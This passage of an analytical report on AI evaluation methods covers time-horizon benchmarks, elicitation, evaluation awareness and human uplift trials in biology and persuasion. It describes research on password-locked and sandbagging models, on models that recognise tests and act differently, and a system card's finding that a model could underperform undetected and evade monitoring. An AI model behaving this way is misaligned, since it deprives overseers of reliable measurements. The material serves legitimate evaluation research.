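| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 |

To rule out a capability, evaluators would need some tasks even longer than these multiples imply. A model whose horizon has grown tenfold would succeed half the time on the longest tasks, and evaluators would need to see it fail consistently.

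If today's limit is 16 hours, the new test needs tasks of 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. Evaluators can still time people on such tasks within a six-month project. A year later, by the same calculation, the test would need tasks of 1,600 hours. Timing one person on one such task would take ten months, longer than the six months allowed for building the whole test. At $100 an hour, timing three people on it would cost $480,000.

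*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* also says that the cost of a useful test keeps rising as models improve. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubts that colleagues could create enough similar software tasks to measure horizons through the end of 2026. By February, AI agents had already written, though imperfectly, programs that would take a person working alone weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler.

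Evaluators can get around some of this by estimating human times, which is much quicker than measuring them and which METR already does for most of its long tasks. They can also build smaller tests more often. A test that takes two months to build and lasts four months needs tasks only about 3.2 times as long as today's limit. This favours teams that can produce a few good tasks every month over teams that release a large collection once a year. It also makes AI help with the coding more valuable, since each month cut from building a test reduces how long its tasks need to be.

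### How much the ceiling matters

METR publishes its data and code, so others can check its analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined how much errors in the human times affect the results. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, ignores those who failed, and treats the average as exact, even when it is based on very few attempts. The reanalysis, for which AI wrote nearly all the code, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

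This is to be expected mathematically. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as the ideal expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend changes only if the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. For example, suppose horizons seem to have grown from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the people who timed the 1-hour tasks would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour ones, horizons actually doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. METR would need to release more data about its testers to settle this.

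For planning, a reliable trend can make up for imprecise estimates of individual models' horizons. When horizons double every 3.6 months, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 shifts the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by a little over four months. A government deciding when to have safeguards ready can tolerate that error. It is a bigger problem for a rule that takes effect at a fixed horizon, because a developer could dispute whether its model had reached the threshold.

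METR's record therefore supports the optimists on one point. Within about a year, METR found faults in its tasks, changed its software, corrected its modelling and published the changes. Outsiders could repeat the calculations without its permission.

METR could correct the statistics in weeks, but it could not produce and time long tasks fast enough to stay ahead of the models. It could measure the trend only up to 16 hours, so it couldn't tell whether progress continued at the same rate beyond that point, which was what people most wanted to know. METR also says it may skip some models or take some time to measure them because its capacity is limited.

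People have used other measures to estimate abilities above the ceiling. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and Naam notes that among the models METR had tested, a rise of about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates are quick and cost almost nothing, but they rely on a relationship found among weaker models also holding for stronger ones. Evaluators would still need some longer tasks to check whether it does.

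Another option is to ask people who work with the models. Anthropic asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Researchers see a model handle long, messy projects that no benchmark includes. But their opinions are harder to audit than a score, and an outsider who doubted their answer could not check it by rerunning a test.

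Sarma and colleagues recommend paying organisations outside the AI companies to produce new assessments continuously, including benchmarks with new questions every month and programs that generate tasks while the test is running. Both would help keep the answers out of training data, but they would prevent saturation only if somebody kept making the questions harder.

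## Getting a model's best performance, and models that recognise tests

When a model does badly on a dangerous-capability test, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored slightly lower than earlier models on some of the company's biology tests. The new models may be a little worse at biology, or the prompts may have suited the earlier ones better.

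Some elicitation methods require much more than others. Rewording a prompt takes minutes, but fine-tuning (training the model further on the kind of task in the test) requires training examples and a level of access that outside evaluators rarely get.

### What two settings did to one score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its scores take into account how many actions a model needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it each state of the game and passes on its moves. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

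The two harnesses differed in what they kept from one move to the next. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew long.

OpenAI had found the problem five weeks earlier, when it looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings and benefits from higher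 scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed an even larger gap.

ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
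| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the last three increases in effort added about 16, 5 and 3 points. An evaluator with only those results might reasonably have concluded that Astra was approaching a limit of around 65 or 70%. But changing the memory settings raised its score to nearly 100%, even with no reasoning before each move. This is evidence against forecasting a model's best performance by extrapolating from how its score rises with effort.

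Both scores are valid, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Someone trying to rule out a danger should use the higher score, since an attacker can use those features too, but measuring progress requires keeping the harness the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

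Astra's 99.9% score on these games doesn't show everything it can do with help. In a third set-up, which let it run its own code, Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and it had not given its human testers comparable tools. Combined performance is usually what matters in a dangerous-capability test.

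### Nobody can say how hard evaluators tried

Evaluators have no accepted measure of elicitation effort. They can report the money, staff time or attempts they used, but none of these reliably tracks how much of the model's ability they brought out. In ARC Prize's tests, the best result with the Standard harness was also the cheapest, and the best result overall cost less than any Standard run.

Listing every method a team tried doesn't solve the problem either. Ten prompts, five sets of tools, four computing budgets and three kinds of fine-tuning give 600 combinations. A team might test 30 of them, and those 30 might not include the one that gets the model's best performance. A developer that would rather its model not cross a threshold also has a reason to stop looking early, and an outsider could not easily tell from its report whether it had.

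It would be more useful to know how often a team's methods bring out an ability the model has. To measure that, somebody has to know in advance whether the model has the ability.

### Abilities that researchers hide on purpose

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found a way to do this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to perform at full strength only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers used the password to see what a model could do, then tried to recover the same performance without it.

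Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples often recovered the ability completely. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even ones locked with different passwords. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, training by trial and error still often worked, but they warned that elicitation without worked examples might be unreliable. That would be a problem for abilities beyond any human expert's, since nobody could write the examples.

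*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used a tougher lock, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. Another technique, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, and its results suggest that combining methods helps.

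These experiments are the best source of known answers that evaluators have. A team can lock a small model, try a method and score the result, probably within days, without waiting for a harm to occur. The team also knows when a method has failed, which evaluators can't know when an ordinary model gets a low score.

The experiments could also measure how reliably elicitation works. Suppose a team tries its usual methods on 20 locked models and recovers the ability in all 20. If those models are a fair sample, the team can be 95% confident that its methods work at least 86% of the time. Now suppose the team thinks a new model has a 50% chance of having some dangerous ability, but the model doesn't show it when tested. If the methods work 86% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 12%.

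Fine-tuning may teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored full performance in models whose performance had been deliberately limited. It sometimes also raised the scores of ordinary models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The distinction matters less if the worry is misuse by someone who has stolen the model, because the thief could do the same training.

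### Planted limits and natural ones

A password-locked model already has the whole ability and needs only the right trigger. Natural limits on performance are often different. GPT-4 Turbo did badly at exploiting software flaws until Naptime gave it suitable tools, and Astra did worse at puzzle games when it couldn't keep its reasoning. Both lacked something outside the model, so a method that always unlocks password-locked models might have failed in both cases.

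The results also depend on how researchers build the lock. Prompting looked adequate for programming tasks until *The Elicitation Game* tried a lock that was harder to break. There is no natural population of hidden abilities to sample fairly, so the 86% in the example above applies only to locks like those the team practised on. Natural limits could also be easier to overcome than these locks, because usually nobody has trained the model to resist elicitation.

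For these reasons, a team that fails to recover planted abilities knows that its methods aren't good enough. Success is weaker evidence, which should make the team more confident, but not 86% confident about a model whose limits arose in some other way.

Saved models could provide a more natural test. Evaluators could give a team a two-year-old model and a fixed budget, then compare the team's result with the best anyone has since got from that model. The best known result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, but the gap would show how far a typical evaluation falls short. Naptime and the ARC-AGI-3 comparison were unplanned versions of this experiment, and evaluators could deliberately run many more.

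### How to tell whether a model has noticed

All this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Researchers have several ways to measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. All the models classified transcripts as tests too often.

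This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. Researchers therefore also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They look for statements that it is being tested and, more broadly, for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

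| Setting | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested far less often in its chain of thought. It recognised tests largely from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would think that most of these tests had gone unnoticed. Relying on direct questions, however, might lead an evaluator to worry about recognition that had no effect on the model's answers. Many of the real conversations wrongly identified as tests came from people trying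 out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

### A bias that may grow with ability

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which an experimental model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run meant to make it more capable. Nobody was training it to detect tests. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warned that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools and obstacles that look designed to test them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released only months earlier.

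Random error shrinks with more trials, and a constant bias cancels out when evaluators compare two models, but a bias that grows with ability does neither and can look like progress. Suppose three successive models each misbehave in 10% of the tests they don't recognise and never in the tests they do. If they recognise 20%, 50% and 80% of the tests, evaluators will record misbehaviour in 8%, 5% and 2% of cases. The models would seem to be getting safer even though their behaviour outside tests hadn't changed.

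It is still uncertain how closely test recognition follows capability. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, attributes the rise in the experimental model mostly to capability training, but the signs in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to the later training meant to align it. If so, developers may be able to reduce the problem by changing how they align models. Some of the increase may also come from models mentioning tests more often rather than noticing more of them. On the other hand, Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can currently measure.

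### What a model thinks the test is for

People usually worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports this. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, the model acted covertly more often.

A later experiment, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found the opposite. It examined how OpenAI's agents respond to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real work. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

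The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. This correlation could have other causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that it was an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling them the right purpose or a wrong one moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

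The comparison has limits, because the real cases only roughly matched the test and six models is a small sample. OpenAI also found that models which did better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them. But the comparison does show that evaluators can't correct for awareness by assuming every model is a bit worse than it looks, because the size and even the direction of the error can depend on what the model infers they want.

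Most of this evidence concerns propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, and it doesn't apply straightforwardly to capability. An evaluator can tell a model that a test is about whether it can write an exploit, but telling it that a test is about whether it respects warnings would give away the answer. Misunderstanding can still lower a capability score, for instance if a model mistakes a hacking task for a test of whether it will refuse. Evaluators can reduce that risk by giving clear instructions and using a version of the model without refusal training. Those steps may not work on a model that has a reason to do badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests Astra could underperform without detection and sometimes evade monitoring.

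### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI goes further and uses real conversations instead of invented ones.

Williams and colleagues start with conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to check the replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the results to forecast how often each kind will occur after release, which OpenAI can later compare with the actual rates.

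GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same as the 5.38% for real ones. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's older tests, built from difficult prompts, did so in 7. The researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the results, so they couldn't adjust them to fit.

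The method didn't beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor. It also badly underestimated how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when there were 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. Engineers can work on reducing those differences and check at each release whether they have succeeded.

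Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that evaluators are trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

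Because a program can calculate a score for realism, researchers can quickly test changes and keep improving it. Williams and colleagues had agents refine both the simulator and the model that judged it over eight rounds. But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice things it missed. OpenAI acknowledges that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise. Evaluators therefore have to keep updating their tests for realism as well as difficulty.

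Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's claims by using a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast using WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. This is surprisingly good for conversations that old.

Ordinary conversations are much less useful for studying severe harm. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Very few users try to make a pathogen, and past conversations can't show what people will attempt once a model gains a new ability. Simulated deployment therefore works best for common kinds of misconduct, and evaluators still need artificial tests for rare and dangerous ones.

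They can make some of those tests from failures that have already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It says that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use, a kind of confirmation that most evaluations lack.

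### Looking inside the model

If evaluators can't hide a test, they may be able to measure the model's recognition of it internally and see how the model behaves when that recognition is suppressed. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test made the model misbehave more in some cases. The model's score with those patterns suppressed gives evaluators a second estimate that depends less on whether the test looked real. But suppression may also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, and researchers don't know whether they have found all the relevant patterns.

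Reading the chain of thought is simpler, but it works only if the model writes down what influences it. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. So if a new model mentions being tested less often, it may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many but mention them less often.

Researchers could test such methods using the same idea as password-locked models. They could train a model to behave differently when it sees a particular sign of a test, then check whether a measurement inside the model detects that recognition. They would know the right answer and could try a new method every few days. The difficulty with planted abilities would remain, because a planted reaction may be much easier to find than one that arose on its own.

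## Trials with people: the slow experiments

A model that scores well on biology questions may still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI help scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have had weaker models than the ones tested alone, but they probably also got much less out of their models than they could have, because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Although the novices outscored the virologists, this doesn't show that they could run a virology laboratory.

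An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who have only the usual tools, such as search engines. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such trials should become standard practice, because most current tests measure what a model produces, not what a person can do with it. They measure uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether people are merely passing on its answers.

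This ratio is unstable when hardly anyone succeeds without help. If one person in the control group succeeds and three in the AI group do, the uplift is 3, but the groups differ by only two people.

The earlier trials mostly tested planning on paper. Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of them gives a ratio of 0.94 for RAND's study of 15 teams planning biological attacks and 1.15 for OpenAI's study of 100 participants, neither significant. Anthropic later reported ratios for Claude Opus 4 of 2.5 on plans for acquiring a bioweapon and 1.82 on reconstructing a virus, so the ratio depends a good deal on the task.

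### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks biologically separate. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

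Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Much of the work came before the experiment began. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get approval from an ethics board, and consult experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, who also assessed the risks of publishing. They needed volunteers who could come in five days a week for eight weeks, and trained everyone in laboratory safety and in using AI.

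The participants then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. They averaged 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. They got no protocols or teaching, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different groups, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

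The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). The groups didn't differ significantly on any individual task either. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

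Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

### What the null result rules out

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters also predicted rates that were too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. In the companion forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite, the predicted rates were 12% without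 AI and 27% with it.

Rare successes make a trial much less sensitive. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power.

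| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |

Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one would therefore take more than five times as many people as Active Site had. If costs rose in proportion, such a trial would cost nearly $11 million, though Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. If 1,000 people were trying to make a weapon, the difference between the two rates would mean 50 more successes.

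The trial is still evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The top of that range would mean a completion rate of about 17% in the AI group, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

To make such claims more exact, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying and then check whether the data rule it out. Active Site's result would have passed with a limit of threefold but not twofold. They also recommend 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold as an example, though that seems high for a weapon that could kill millions. Detecting a fivefold increase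 from 5% to 25% with that power takes about 76 people in each group, almost exactly the number Active Site had.

Trials need fewer people to detect an effect if they measure something that more people achieve. As the table shows, detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% takes only 55 people per group. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Yet the AI group completed slightly fewer core sequences, so evaluators can't assume that people who get further will also finish more often.

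The set-up also differed from a real attempt in ways that a larger sample would not fix. Participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks, which made things easier for them. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph. A determined attacker would probably use AI more skilfully and might also have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

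### Two doublings later

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it quadrupled in that time. This is a rough estimate, because the trend comes mainly from software work. But Righetti counts four frontier models that launched while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so the results don't describe either model well.

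Laboratory work took only two of the eight months. The other six came after the last session, and a team with its analysis ready could shorten them considerably. Righetti proposes running a trial every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model between trials. With an eight-month delay, the models in the latest published trial would be between 8 and 14 months old, or two to three and a half doublings behind. Publishing a month after the last session would cut their age to between 3 and 9 months.

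He adds that this works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them well, especially on the operational side. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would be even harder, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

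Some of the 2025 findings do not depend on the model tested. The internet group showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. More than half of that group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although many people had expected them to need one. Anyone planning another trial can use those numbers to choose its size.

The estimate of uplift has held up much less well, and so has one popular explanation for it. Some people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice and not from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what SecureBio and RAND found in the participants' transcripts and notebooks. In the DNA-assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials. The original coding counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but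 only 12 completed the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main problem.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them (41%) did. If better advice had led all 60 to use the right pieces and method, and 41% had still succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions.

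This reanalysis came more than 16 months, or four doublings, after the trial began. It also suggests that evaluators can reuse a trial by putting the novices' recorded questions to each new model and having experts mark the advice. They could find out within days whether the new model repeats the old mistakes, though not what a novice would do next with a better answer.

No published laboratory trial seems to have used 2026 models yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. It contrasts that trial with a 2026 study of work done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

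The AI developer Reflection was still at an early stage with its own laboratory trials in November. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either its model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection wrote that because the sample was small and had a significant outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample with an outlier supports only the weaker conclusion that the trial couldn't show whether either model offers material uplift.

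### Why persuasion is quicker to test

Experiments with people don't have to be this slow. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

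The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of only about 1.5 points either way.

The researchers then tested whether speed and message length explained the AI system's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and length in the second experiment, its lead over a group of coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

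The dates of a later follow-up imply that the first conversations took place around November 2025 and the donation experiment in the spring of 2026. The results came out in June. The project therefore took about as long as Active Site's trial from first session to publication, but it included four experiments, so later ones could build on earlier results and test models released while the work was under way. To check whether bad advice caused its null result, Active Site would have needed another eight weeks in a laboratory.

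Persuasion is quick to test mainly because the outcome appears as soon as the conversation ends and researchers can safely measure actual persuasion. Changing someone's view of a policy or persuading them to give 20 pence to charity does little harm. Every participant also gives a number between 0 and 100, which is more informative than recording whether they succeed at something one person in 20 achieves. Cyberattacks fall in between, since novices can safely attack a simulated network while a program records how far they get. Meta ran a cybersecurity trial with 62 of its own volunteers and found no significant uplift.

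Even here, the more important outcome, how long the persuasion lasts, was slow to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. People worried about elections need to know how much of the effect remains on polling day, and running more tests in parallel won't provide that measurement any sooner. Unlike voters, the participants were also paid for their attention.

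### Limit evals, and forecasting between trials

Weapons trials can't be run this quickly, so evaluators have to decide what to use them for. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each capability threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. Its example is a test in which an AI model guides an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Active Site's trial comes fairly close, but it split the work into separate tasks and supplied the laboratory.

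A limit eval is useful even before anyone runs it, because evaluators can design quick tests of the skills it requires. Once models pass those, somebody has to run the limit eval itself. Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit eval and still be unable to cause a catastrophe in practice. But since no harder test would be available, he thinks people should assume a strong possibility that a model that passes could cause one, and pay for costly safeguards.

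Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to forecast uplift for new models. They would fit an equation that predicts uplift from a model's scores on several benchmarks, and run trials with people only for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a set level. This would reduce the delay from months to hours if the relationship between scores and uplift held from one generation of models to the next.

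There is currently too little data to fit such an equation. The nine evaluations in their survey used different tasks and scoring, and data was released for only one. At two trials a year, collecting ten comparable results would take five years. By then, models would probably have saturated most of the benchmarks in the equation. Researchers could get several results from one trial by giving different groups models of different ages. But each group would need enough people of its own, which could mean hundreds if success rates were as low as Active Site's.

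## Evidence from real use and incidents

Even if an equation could predict the results of uplift trials from other tests, it would not show whether any of these tests forecast real harm. To learn that, evaluators need real-world outcomes, and severe harms are rare. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a test implies that a new model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The chance that nobody succeeds that year is 54% if the test is right and 82% if the model makes no difference, so a year without an attack is only weak evidence against the test.

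Acting on a test result can also hide whether the result was right. If a developer finds that a model is dangerous and adds safeguards that work, no harm follows, and the test looks like a false alarm. Most outcomes also come only after release, when developers can see how people use their models and how often safeguards block a request, but outsiders mostly see what developers choose to publish.

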